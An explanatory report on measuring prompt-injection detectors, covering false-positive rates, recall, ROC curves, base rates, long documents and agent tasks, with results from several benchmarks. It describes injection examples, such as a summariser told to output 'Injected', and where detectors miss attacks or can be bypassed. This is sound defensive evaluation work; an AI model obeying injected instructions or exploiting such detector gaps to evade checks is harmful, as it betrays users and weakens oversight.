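# How prompt-injection detectors trade false alarms against missed attacks, and what combining them gains

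## What does a prompt-injection detector do, and how are its errors counted?

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. A program that summarises documents sends the model its own instruction and the document as a single piece of text. If the document also contains instructions, the model may follow those instead. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summariser that receives the American Declaration of Independence with an added line telling the model to ignore its task and output the word "Injected." The model outputs that word instead of a summary. This is harmless, but an email assistant with the same weakness could send spam for an attacker.

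An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool output. Indirect injections matter most for agents, applications where a language model calls tools (such as an email search, a calendar or a bank's transaction list) and reads what they return. Any of these tools can return text that an outsider wrote. Jailbreaks are a separate problem because a jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its safety training, whereas an injection may contain an innocent request.

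A prompt-injection detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. The detector and the rule that turns its score into "allow" or "block" together make up a gate. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines a gate that stands in front of the language model, takes in one text at a time with no memory of earlier ones, and either blocks the text or passes it on unchanged. In an agent, the gate stands between the tools and the model. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), the application responds to an alarm there by dropping the tool output, or by stopping the task and asking a person.

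Developers like detectors because they can add one without retraining the model. The model's provider can also run one for all its customers. Jacob and colleagues consider this harder, because the provider's detector must avoid flagging a vast amount of ordinary chat that almost never contains an injection.

### The signals in use

Detectors differ in the property they measure, their signal. Five kinds are in common use, and each has its own weaknesses.

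- **Pattern rules** look for known phrasings, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions.
- **Trained text classifiers** learn from examples that people have labelled as attack or harmless. The simplest weigh individual words and word pairs. Others start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The most common today are small language models with further training for this one task, among them Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions of 22 and 86 million parameters.
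- **Language models used as judges** answer a question about the text. Liu gave two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request and one tool output, asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, instead had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write down a probability of attack.
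- **Probes** ignore the wording and read a model's internal activity while it processes the text. A probe is usually a very simple classifier with that activity as its input.
- **Measures of style or structure** concern how a text is put together. A perplexity filter, for example, measures how improbable the wording is to a language model. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, built a structural score that adds 3.6 points for an explicit attempt to override instructions, 3.1 for imitating the markers of a system message and 1.2 for giving the model a new role. It uses rules to do this, so the line between the first kind of signal and the last is not a sharp one.

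### Four outcomes and two thresholds

A detector can flag an attack (a true positive) or let a harmless text pass (a true negative). It can also err by missing an attack (a false negative) or flagging a harmless text (a false positive). Liu found a false positive in a simulated banking task. The password-change tool returned the message "Password updated.", and PIGuard, an openly available classifier, gave it the maximum score of 1.00. An application that drops flagged outputs would have failed the task even though it contained no attack.

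A text counts as harmless here if it contains no injection, even if it is offensive or breaks some other rule. Jacob and colleagues use "benign" in the same sense. Text that merely resembles an attack, such as an article about prompt injection, is also harmless, and flagging it because of that resemblance is called over-defence.

Most detectors give each input a score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks inputs that score at or above a threshold. In an invented test, the same detector runs at two thresholds on 1,000 harmless inputs and 100 attacks.

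| | Block at 0.9 and above | Block at 0.5 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Attacks missed | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 10 | 65 |
| Harmless inputs passed | 990 | 935 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 6.5% |
| Precision | 86% | 58% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the gate flags. It is 60 of 100 at the higher threshold and 90 of 100 at the lower one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the gate flags, which is 10 of 1,000 at the higher threshold and 65 of 1,000 at the lower one. The recall and FPR at a given threshold are called its operating point. Every text flagged at a higher threshold is also flagged at a lower one, so lowering the threshold can raise recall, FPR or both, but can't reduce either.

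Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 60 of 70 in the first column and 90 of 155 in the second. Unlike recall and FPR, it depends on how common attacks are, and it falls when they are rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook, write it as

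F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + r × FPR),

where r is the number of harmless inputs per attack, here 10. Both columns come out at 12/17, or 0.71. By this measure the two gates are equally good, though one blocks six and a half times as many harmless texts as the other. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is worse still as a guide: a gate that never blocked anything would score 91% on this test.

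Raising the threshold on a real detector also reduces both the attacks it catches and its false alarms. Jacob and colleagues ran the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard on about 24,000 inputs. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 22.8% of attacks and 2.9% of harmless inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.999 lowered those rates to 17.0% and 1.8%. Getting the FPR down to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%. A score of 0.999 from such a detector does not mean a 99.9% chance of attack.

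An FPR also depends on the unit being counted. Some detectors cut a long document into overlapping windows and flag the document if any window scores too high. If each window has a false-positive rate p and there are N windows, the document's rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document. The formula treats the windows as independent, but overlapping windows tend to err together, so the true figure would be lower, though still above the per-window rate. Liu therefore counts whole tasks as well as single tool outputs, and treats a task as blocked if the gate flags any of its outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of 339 harmless outputs, which blocked 59.8% of the 97 tasks they came from.

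### The ROC curve and the area under it

Lowering the threshold from its highest value to its lowest takes a detector through all its operating points. Plotting these points with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis gives the detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where the detector blocks nothing, to the top-right corner, where it blocks everything. A detector that blocked texts at random would sit on the diagonal between these corners.

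Hardt and Recht also use "ROC curve" for the best recall that any possible rule could reach at each FPR. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule blocks a text when it is more than a certain number of times likelier to occur among attacks than among harmless inputs. Nobody knows those likelihoods for natural language, so a detector's score is a stand-in for their ratio, and a real detector's curve lies on or below the ideal one. The frontier curve of a set of detectors shows the best recall reachable with them at each FPR. For a single detector, the frontier is its own ROC curve.

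Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUC (or AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. But the AUC averages over every FPR from 0 to 100%, while a detector in practical use can only operate at the low FPRs on the far left of the curve. The first percentage point of FPR contributes at most 0.01 to the area.

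Suppose, as an extreme case, that 20 of 1,000 harmless inputs score above every attack and the other 980 score below every attack. The AUC is 0.98, which looks excellent. But an FPR of 1% allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to fall among those 20 inputs, above all the attacks, and recall is zero. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which deals with tampered signals in a surgical robot, describes the same problem, in which a few clean inputs with very high scores can leave the AUC intact and still determine where the threshold must go.

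Published tests of prompt-injection detectors show milder versions of this. In each pair below, the detector with the higher AUC catches fewer attacks at 1% FPR.

| Test | Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, about 24,000 inputs | FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% |
| | FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% |
| Lan and colleagues, 47,611 inputs | GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.897 | 8.4% |
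| | Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% |
| Liu, 1,017 tool outputs | Sheltron, with the user's request | 0.91 | 9.0% |
| | Sheltron alone | 0.86 | 20.1% |

FLAN-T5 is a family of Google language models that Jacob and colleagues trained as detectors. The smallest had an AUC of 0.942 and a recall of 7.6%. Jev is a commercial model built to output probabilities for decisions, and Sheltron is a small classifier for agent inputs. Liu's pair is based on the least data, since 1% of that test's 585 harmless outputs is about six. Sheltron's makers also do not document supplying it with the user's request.

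A high proportion of attacks in the test set can also inflate a detector's score. Lan and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.977 for the GPT-5.5 judge, but they note that attacks made up 88.2% of their inputs. A detector that assigned scores at random would reach about 0.88 on such a set.

F1 misleads because it describes a detector at a single threshold, often the default of 0.5, and on a single collection of harmless texts. The score therefore depends on where the threshold falls as well as on how well the detector ranks texts, and it may not hold for other harmless texts. Shire and Kim's detector had an F1 above 0.98 on data like its training data but blocked roughly a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the result doesn't estimate the false-alarm rate on everyday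 traffic.

Akinrele and Gowda used macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless inputs. On a test of 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts with suspicious wording, a simple word-weighting classifier scored 0.81, and a trained DeBERTa model, which is a larger neural classifier, scored 0.73. At 1% FPR, DeBERTa had the higher recall, 35% compared with 23%, but its recall varied widely across three training runs, so the difference may not be reliable.

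Recall at a fixed low FPR avoids these problems, but it needs many harmless examples. Akinrele and Gowda's test set from familiar sources had only 40, so one false alarm means an FPR of 2.5%, and a figure "at 1%" depends on the highest-scoring harmless text. A high AUC from a small test set can also be fragile. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.998 for a probe on an agent that operates a computer screen, tested on 20 recorded task runs. Further checks suggested that the probe may have detected overlaid text on the screen, whether or not the text was malicious.

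### Missed attacks and successful attacks

All of these measures compare whether an injection is present with whether the detector flags it. They don't measure whether the model then obeys the injection. The attack success rate measures this as the share of attacks that make the model or agent do what the attacker wanted.

Suppose a model with no gate would obey 15 of 100 attacks. A gate flags 90 of the 100, and the model obeys two of the ten that get through. Recall is 90%, the miss rate is 10% and the attack success rate is 2%. The gate has prevented 13 successful attacks, and the other 77 attacks it flagged are ones the model would have ignored anyway. Multiplying the miss rate by the model's 15% rate of obedience without a gate gives an estimated success rate of 1.5%. That estimate is reliable only if the model obeys missed attacks about as often as it obeys attacks overall, and there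 is no general reason to expect this.

Some papers measure only detection, while others also measure whether the attack achieves its goal. Shire and Kim define a successful attack as one that the detector passes, and state that this does not mean the model carries out the attacker's intent. Liu replays a benchmark's tool calls without running a language model, and labels an output as injected if it differs from the output of the same call in a clean environment. This gives reliable counts of misses and false alarms but cannot show what an agent would have done next. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web pages, measures detection and attack success separately. To measure attack success, it uses 1,024 cases per target and counts a case as a success if at least one attempt achieves the attacker's goal. It also reports the success rate for first attempts alone, which can only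 be equal or lower because the attacker has had no chance to revise.

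## How low must the false-positive rate be?

Harmless text usually far outnumbers attacks, so even an FPR of 1% can make most alarms false. Suppose a gate with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1% screens 1,000,000 harmless inputs and 1,000 attacks. It flags 900 of the attacks and 10,000 of the harmless inputs, so 900 of its 10,900 alarms are real, a precision of about 8%.

### Precision when attacks are rare

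Let π be the share of attacks among all inputs. Correct alarms then make up π × recall of the traffic and false alarms make up (1 − π) × FPR, so

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

Better recall hardly helps, because a gate that caught all 1,000 attacks would still have a precision of only 9%. For precision to reach 50%, false alarms can't outnumber true ones. That allows at most 900 false alarms in 1,000,000, an FPR of 0.09%. A precision of 90% requires an FPR of 0.01%.

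Those figures hold recall at 90%, but a real detector loses recall as its threshold rises. The table applies measured rates to the same invented traffic. The rates come from the best detector that Jacob and colleagues trained, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| FPR | Recall | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 52 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 122 | 5,000 | 15% |
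| 0.1% | 65.3% | 347 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 525 | 500 | 49% |

At the strictest setting, the detector misses more than half of the attacks, and its precision is still just under 50%. Even these rates may be better than it would achieve on new data, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they tested on. They advise others to use separate data. The test also had only about 24,000 inputs, so an FPR of 0.05% amounts to no more than a dozen false alarms.

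Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for two detectors they had trained. They held each detector's recall and FPR fixed and varied the ratio of harmless inputs to attacks. The precision of the better one, a DeBERTa model, fell from 0.893 at 90:10 to 0.431 at 99:1 and 0.070 at 999:1. The precision of DistilBERT, a smaller model, fell from 0.813 to 0.284 and 0.038 at the same ratios.

The FPR also depends on the kind of harmless text. DeBERTa's was about 1.2% on ordinary harmless text and 31.4% on the security-related prompts from public sources. If 5% of a product's harmless traffic resembled those prompts, the overall FPR would be about 2.75%, and precision at 999:1 would fall by roughly half.

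Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on detectors that read records of finished agent sessions. One detector, with an AUC of 0.879, raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one when 2% of sessions were attacked, a precision of 0.076. That precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 when they changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from hijacks. They also audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

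Precision on a test set like these is no guide to precision in use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from another field. Its detector had an average precision of 0.955 on two collections in which at least 82% of the items were actual positives. On a third collection, where the share was 10.5%, precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 predicted by the formula above. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation took only the FPR from the first two collections and used the third collection's own recall and share of positives.

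Developers rarely know the share of attacks in their own traffic. Shire and Kim call 999:1 realistic, while Abbasi and colleagues expect the share of hijacked sessions to be small and unknown. In principle, a developer could work it out from the proportion of inputs that the gate flags:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

In the opening example, the gate flags 1.09% of all inputs, which gives the correct estimate that 0.1% of inputs are attacks. But when attacks are this rare, a small error in the FPR can make the estimate useless. If the developer believed the FPR to be 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would be negative.

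Confirming a very low FPR also requires a lot of harmless text. If a gate flags none of n independent harmless inputs, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% therefore requires about 3,300 harmless inputs with no false alarms. In Liu's tests, Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of 339 harmless tool outputs. That result is compatible with an FPR of up to about 0.9%, and the detector flagged 0.7% of a second set of 1,533 outputs.

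### Long documents and long tasks

A detector that reads a long document in windows can raise a false alarm on any of them. DeFuse, the detector introduced in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, looks for injections that wait for a later event before taking effect. It scores windows of 15 words, each starting five words after the last, and gives the document the score of its highest-scoring window. If each window had a false-positive rate p of 1% and the windows were independent, the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^N, would give a document with N = 402 windows a false-positive rate of 98%.

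The paper also measured how often DeFuse flagged harmless documents at a fixed threshold of 0.5, using 500 documents of each length. The last column below shows the rate expected if each window independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm. The 2% figure was chosen for this report to fit the measurements.

| Words | Windows | Harmless documents flagged | Expected at 2% per window |
|---|---|---|---|
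| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The formula fits well, even though neighbouring windows share two-thirds of their words and are almost certainly not independent. A document's FPR depends on how strongly its windows' results are correlated. At 1% per window, if all 402 windows in a document always gave the same result, the document's FPR would also be 1%. If only each group of three neighbouring windows always gave the same result, the document would have 134 independent chances of a false alarm and an FPR of 74%.

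Such local clustering is hard to see in the table because it looks like a lower per-window rate at every length. Clustering across a whole document would make the FPR rise more slowly with length, because a harmless text on a subject prone to false alarms would trigger many windows while most long texts triggered none. The measurements show little of this, but the test documents were slices of a pooled email collection, so a long slice could mix several unrelated emails. Results may differ for a contract or report on a single subject.

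A fixed threshold causes most of the damage here. DeFuse still ranked 2,000-word documents well, with an AUC of 0.9978, and a higher threshold caught 96.8% of the attacks without flagging any of the 500 harmless documents. A gate can therefore use a stricter threshold for longer texts. For a target document-level FPR of α, solving the formula for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N), which is close to α/N when α is small.

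For a target of 1% and 402 windows, p is 0.0025%, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows. Setting p to α/N keeps the false-positive rate for the whole document at or below α however the windows are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. If the windows err together, this threshold is stricter than necessary and lowers recall. A developer can avoid this by scoring whole harmless documents of similar length and choosing the threshold that only a share α of them exceed.

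A single threshold works badly across documents of different lengths. The paper set a threshold on emails from the Enron collection, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and applied it to other sources. The rate was 5.8% on other Enron emails, with a median length of 200 words, but 46.0% on Wikipedia articles, with a median of 979 words, and 83.9% on government reports, with a median of 6,690. The paper attributes the increase to the number of windows. The number of windows can't explain all of it, because the rates still ranged from 3.6% for Enron to 8.5% for Wikipedia when every document was cut to 100 words.

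False alarms also compound across an agent's tool outputs. If an agent reads 20 outputs during a task and the gate has an FPR of 1% on each, it raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of harmless tasks. Keeping that to 1% of tasks requires an FPR of about 0.05% per output.

Liu's replay of 97 harmless tasks tests the independence assumption. The tasks produced 339 tool outputs, an average of 3.5 per task. Three detectors flagged nearly the same share of outputs but would have stopped quite different shares of the tasks.

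| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks stopped if independent | Tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The third column is calculated as if every task had the average number of outputs, which makes its figures slightly too high. Even allowing for this, Prompt Guard 1's false alarms clearly cluster in certain tasks, probably because outputs from the same tool look alike, so a detector that flags one tends to flag the next. Clustering means that fewer tasks are affected, but retrying doesn't help the affected users, since a detector of this kind gives the same text the same score.

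Lowering the FPR enough to protect long tasks from false alarms can remove most of a gate's benefit. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* applied a retrained DeFuse to recorded tool outputs from 1,556 attacks on an agent. Without a gate, 34.3% of the attacks succeeded. At an FPR of 5% per output, 3.0% succeeded, and at 0.10%, 25.8% did. The researchers aimed for 1%, but no threshold could achieve it because 4.5% of the harmless outputs scored 0.9999 or more, too close together to separate finely enough. The test did not measure how many harmless tasks the gate would stop, but at 5% per output, an agent reading 20 independent outputs per task would meet at least one false alarm in 64% of its harmless tasks.

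### Choosing a threshold from costs

Whether that is too many depends on what each kind of error costs. If C_miss is the cost of a missed attack and C_false the cost of a false alarm, the average cost per input is

π × (1 − recall) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false.

A lower threshold shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Let r again be the number of harmless inputs per attack, and k the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one missed attack. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of FPR adds more than r/k percentage points of recall. The best threshold is at the point on the ROC curve where the slope has fallen to r/k.

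Jacob and colleagues' detector shows how this works. Going from an FPR of 0.05% to 0.1% adds 17.8 points of recall, a rate of 356 points per point of FPR. The rate is 56 between 0.1% and 0.5%, and 14 between 0.5% and 1%. With 1,000 harmless inputs per attack, the cheapest of the four settings is:

- 1% if a missed attack costs more than about 71 false alarms
- 0.5% if it costs between 18 and 71
- 0.1% if it costs between 3 and 18
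- 0.05% if it costs between 1 and 3.

Below that, it would be cheaper to run no gate at all.

Low precision alone therefore doesn't rule out a gate. Jacob and colleagues argue that because attacks are rare, a low FPR matters more than catching every attack. That follows if a missed attack and a false alarm do about the same harm. If a missed attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the setting with 9% precision does the least total harm of the four. The harm from a missed attack should be averaged over all missed attacks, including those the model ignores. If the model obeys 2% of the attacks that get through, and each success does as much harm as 5,000 false alarms, then k is 100.

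If a detector's score were a true probability of attack, the developer could block any text scoring above 1/(1 + k), which is about 1% when k is 100, without using the curve. Real scores are seldom true probabilities, particularly when half of the training examples were attacks. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 has a similar flaw. Shire and Kim chose theirs that way on a validation set in which 51% of the inputs were attacks, so their threshold suits traffic with the same share of attacks.

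No single FPR is right for every product. The figures below are invented to show how far the answer can move.

| Product | Harmless inputs per attack (r) | Cost of a miss, in false alarms (k) | Recall points needed per point of FPR (r/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Mail scanner | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Agent with payment rights | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

People who type into a chat product have little reason to attack themselves, so nearly every alarm on their messages is false. Even the steepest measured part of Jacob and colleagues' curve, from no gate to an FPR of 0.05%, gains only about 950 points of recall per point of FPR. On these numbers, the product should screen only material from outside, such as uploaded files and web pages. A model provider that can't tell typed messages from outside material needs an FPR well below 0.05%. Jacob and colleagues doubt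 that any provider would accept blocking 3% of harmless use.

For the mail scanner, the 0.5% setting does the least total harm of the four. That rate applies to whole messages. A detector with DeFuse's windows would split a 200-word email into 38 windows, and each could have an FPR of only about 0.013% to keep the whole message at 0.5%. A false alarm does fairly little harm if the recipient can retrieve the message from quarantine. It does more if the scanner deletes the message, so the threshold should then be set for a lower FPR.

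An FPR above 1% seems justified for the payment agent, since a missed attack could send money to a thief. But at 1% per output, the gate already stops 18% of harmless tasks that involve 20 outputs. The harm from each false alarm is also unlikely to stay constant as alarms accumulate. Akinrele and Gowda list the loss of users' trust in the safeguard among the harms, along with interrupted work and operating costs. The application could instead vary the threshold with what the agent is allowed to do next, setting it lower before a payment and higher while the agent can only read. It should base the threshold on the agent's permissions rather than the format of the text, because Shire and Kim warn that a threshold that depends on features an attacker controls may open a new way past the gate.

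## What do measured trade-off curves look like, and do their thresholds hold elsewhere?

A measured ROC curve describes a detector on one set of texts. The harmless texts determine the FPR at each threshold and the attacks determine the recall, so replacing either group moves the curve even if the detector stays the same. For example, the DeBERTa detector that Shire and Kim trained caught 98.4% of the attacks in their test at an FPR of 1% on ordinary harmless text. On harmless security-related prompts from public sources, it had to flag at least about 23% of the prompts to catch roughly 90% of the attacks.

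### One detector on six kinds of text

Shire and Kim designed their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, to measure false alarms as carefully as missed attacks. They trained three detectors for it. The simplest is a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which weight words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. The other two are DistilBERT and DeBERTa. For comparison, they also ran four ready-made models without retraining them. ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI are prompt-injection classifiers, while Shire and Kim class Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as general safety filters.

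The main collection holds 35,000 texts, just over half of them attacks. The three detectors were trained on 27,093 of these, 3,989 were used to choose thresholds, and 3,918 were kept for testing. Each additional test set contains a different kind of text. The table gives DeBERTa's results at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

| Test set | Texts | DeBERTa's result |
|---|---|---|
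| Ordinary text, similar to the training data | 3,918 | F1 0.988, FPR 1.2% |
| Harmless security-related prompts from public sources | 872 | FPR 31.4% |
| Harmless security-related prompts written for the benchmark | 600 | FPR 48.1% |
| Attacks with disguised characters | 405 | Recall 98.7% |
| Medical, legal, financial and programming text | 2,000 | F1 0.960 |
| Text in unusual formats | 1,998 | FPR 81.1% |

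The recall on disguised attacks is less reassuring than it looks, because the training data contained the same kinds of disguise. The figure for unusual formats is worse than everyday use would produce, because the harmless half of that test consists of reformatted prompts from the two security-related sets, and DeBERTa flagged 38% of those sets before any reformatting. The format still clearly matters. Wrapping the prompts in JSON, a data format that many tools return, gave an FPR of 72%, and adding an opening that resembled a system prompt gave 92%.

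An average over several subjects can hide missed attacks in one subject and false alarms in another. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the attacks phrased as programming text, with a false positive rate of 2.9%. The TF-IDF detector caught 96.8% of the attacks in legal text but flagged 25.2% of the harmless legal passages. DistilBERT would need a lower threshold for programming text, and the TF-IDF detector would need a higher one for legal text.

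### The threshold sweep

To test whether a better threshold could solve the problem, Shire and Kim set two targets for the detectors they had trained. One was an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set. With that set's mix of attacks and harmless text, a detector has to catch at least 90% of attacks to reach it. The other was an FPR of at most 10% on the 872 security-related prompts from public sources, though a 10% FPR would be too high for many products.

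They trained each detector five times, each time with a different random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples). They then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on every trained copy. No detector met both targets at any threshold in any run.

| Detector | Thresholds with the best F1 on the validation data | FPR on public-source prompts at those thresholds | Lowest FPR with F1 of at least 0.95 |
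|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.010 to 0.904 | 32.8% | 22.6% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112 to 0.664 | 47.1% | 27.7% |
| TF-IDF | 0.518 in every run | 45.1% | 24.1% |

The last two columns are averages over the five runs. The lowest FPRs are best cases, since the researchers found them by looking at the test results, which a developer choosing a threshold in advance can't do. These FPRs don't establish which detector is best, because they varied widely between runs, from 15.0% to 31.1% for DeBERTa and from 12.3% to 38.8% for DistilBERT.

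Moving the threshold helps so little because most scores are extreme. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of the harmless security-related prompts scored 0.9 or more and 63% scored 0.1 or less. A moderate change of threshold could affect only the remaining 5% or so. A very high threshold prevents some of the false alarms among prompts that scored 0.9 or more, but it also starts to let attacks through.

DeBERTa's best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across training runs that differed only in their random seed. Its F1 was almost the same over a wide range of thresholds, so small random differences in training could determine which threshold scored highest. This matters little on ordinary text, where nearly any threshold works. But a threshold of 0.5 in one trained copy isn't necessarily stricter than 0.1 in another, so a developer who needs a particular low FPR should choose the threshold again after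 every retraining.

The finding applies to three detectors and one pair of targets. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 8.3% of the public-source prompts at its default threshold, which meets the second target. It caught 85.8% of attacks in the ordinary test set, for an F1 of 0.904. Developers who could tolerate missing one attack in seven might prefer it to any of the three trained detectors, though it flagged 41.0% of the security-related prompts written for the benchmark. When Shire and Kim lowered its threshold to 0.002, the value that gave the best F1 on their validation data, recall rose to 91.3%, but the FPR on the two security-related sets combined rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

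### Why extra training examples helped on only one set of prompts

Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by training on more harmless text of the kind that detectors wrongly flag. They added 419 harmless prompts with security-related wording to the training data and retrained the two neural detectors, again five times each.

| FPR on harmless security-related prompts | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
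|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public sources | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the benchmark. On the prompts from public sources, the examples made no difference for DeBERTa, and DistilBERT's improvement varied too much between runs to be reliable. Testing only on the first set would therefore have overstated the benefit. F1 stayed the same on the ordinary test set but fell slightly for both detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text.

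The most likely reason is that the added examples were much closer in style to the prompts written for the benchmark than to the ones from public sources, so the detectors could learn to recognise that style as harmless without learning what separates an attack from a text about attacks. The number of examples doesn't seem to have been the problem, because the FPR on public-source prompts showed no downward trend across runs with 100, 200, 300 and 419 of them. Examples taken from the public sources might work better, but the researchers did not try this.

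How often DeBERTa flagged public-source prompts varied with their form and source. It flagged 59.1% of those in the form of an instruction, such as a request to play a role or run a script, and 24.7% of the others. The source still mattered after allowing for this difference in form. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant, and 4.7% of those from Dolly, a set of prompts and answers that Databricks employees wrote.

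The training data may partly explain this. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote every harmless training text that came from a public collection, whereas the LMSYS prompts are in users' own words. Detectors trained on these texts may have learned to associate polished wording with harmlessness. Shire and Kim don't test this, and the low rate on Dolly suggests that it can't be the full explanation.

The TF-IDF detector is simple enough to inspect directly. The words that count most towards an alarm include "tool", "disregard", "system" and "instructions". Terms about overriding instructions appear in 22.7% of the public-source prompts, all of which are harmless. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85. The neural detectors make similar mistakes, but these can't be explained by reading a list of weights.

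### Recall from 0.9% to 99.8% at the same false-positive rate

In October 2026, Lan and colleagues published a test of four detectors. They chose the prompts and settings on separate data and did not change them afterward. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector caught more than one attack in eight.

| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
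| Jev | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 8.4% | 82.9% | 13.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 1.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.3% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, neither version of Prompt Guard 2 did appreciably better than blocking texts at random. At the default threshold of 0.5, both flagged a larger share of the harmless texts than of the attacks.

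These results depend a good deal on where the texts came from, although the high share of attacks, 88.2%, doesn't in itself affect recall or FPR. BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections in emails, tables and other documents, supplied 36,075 of the 41,981 attacks. PIDS-Bench supplied 5,488 of the 5,630 harmless texts, including prompts that its makers chose because they resemble attacks. The test therefore mostly compares one benchmark's attacks with another's harmless texts.

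An FPR of 1% allows only 56 false alarms on 5,630 harmless texts, so a small group of them with high scores may explain much of the low recall, although Lan and colleagues don't break the figure down far enough to confirm this. They give no confidence intervals and describe their pooled results as a summary of this mixture, not a general ranking. The test is good evidence that these detectors can fail badly on a difficult mixture, but it doesn't show how they would perform on one company's email.

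OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a documentation page for its Guardrails software, reports a recall of 99.8% for GPT-5, also at an FPR of 1%. The GPT-5.5 judge in the table above, a later model in the same family, had a recall of 8.4%. Both figures are called recall, but they measure largely different things.

The guardrail checks whether an agent's tool call, or the data a tool returns, fits the user's request, whereas Lan and colleagues asked whether a text contained an injection. If a user asks about the weather and the agent tries to wire money, the guardrail should raise an alarm even if nobody injected anything. It should also raise one if a weather tool returns the user's bank balance. Some injections change only the wording of an answer and never lead to an odd tool call, and some odd tool calls are the agent's own mistakes.

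The guardrail also has more information, because it receives the user's request along with the action or the data. An instruction to forward an invoice may be an attack or what the user wanted, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text of the instruction alone.

The test data differ as well. OpenAI used 1,000 synthetic records of agent sessions it generated, half of which contain a misaligned action. In its published example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. Such obvious cases are probably easier to detect than an attack that asks for something close to the user's own task. The sample is also small. With 500 records of each kind, an FPR of 1% means five false alarms, and a recall of 99.8% means one miss.

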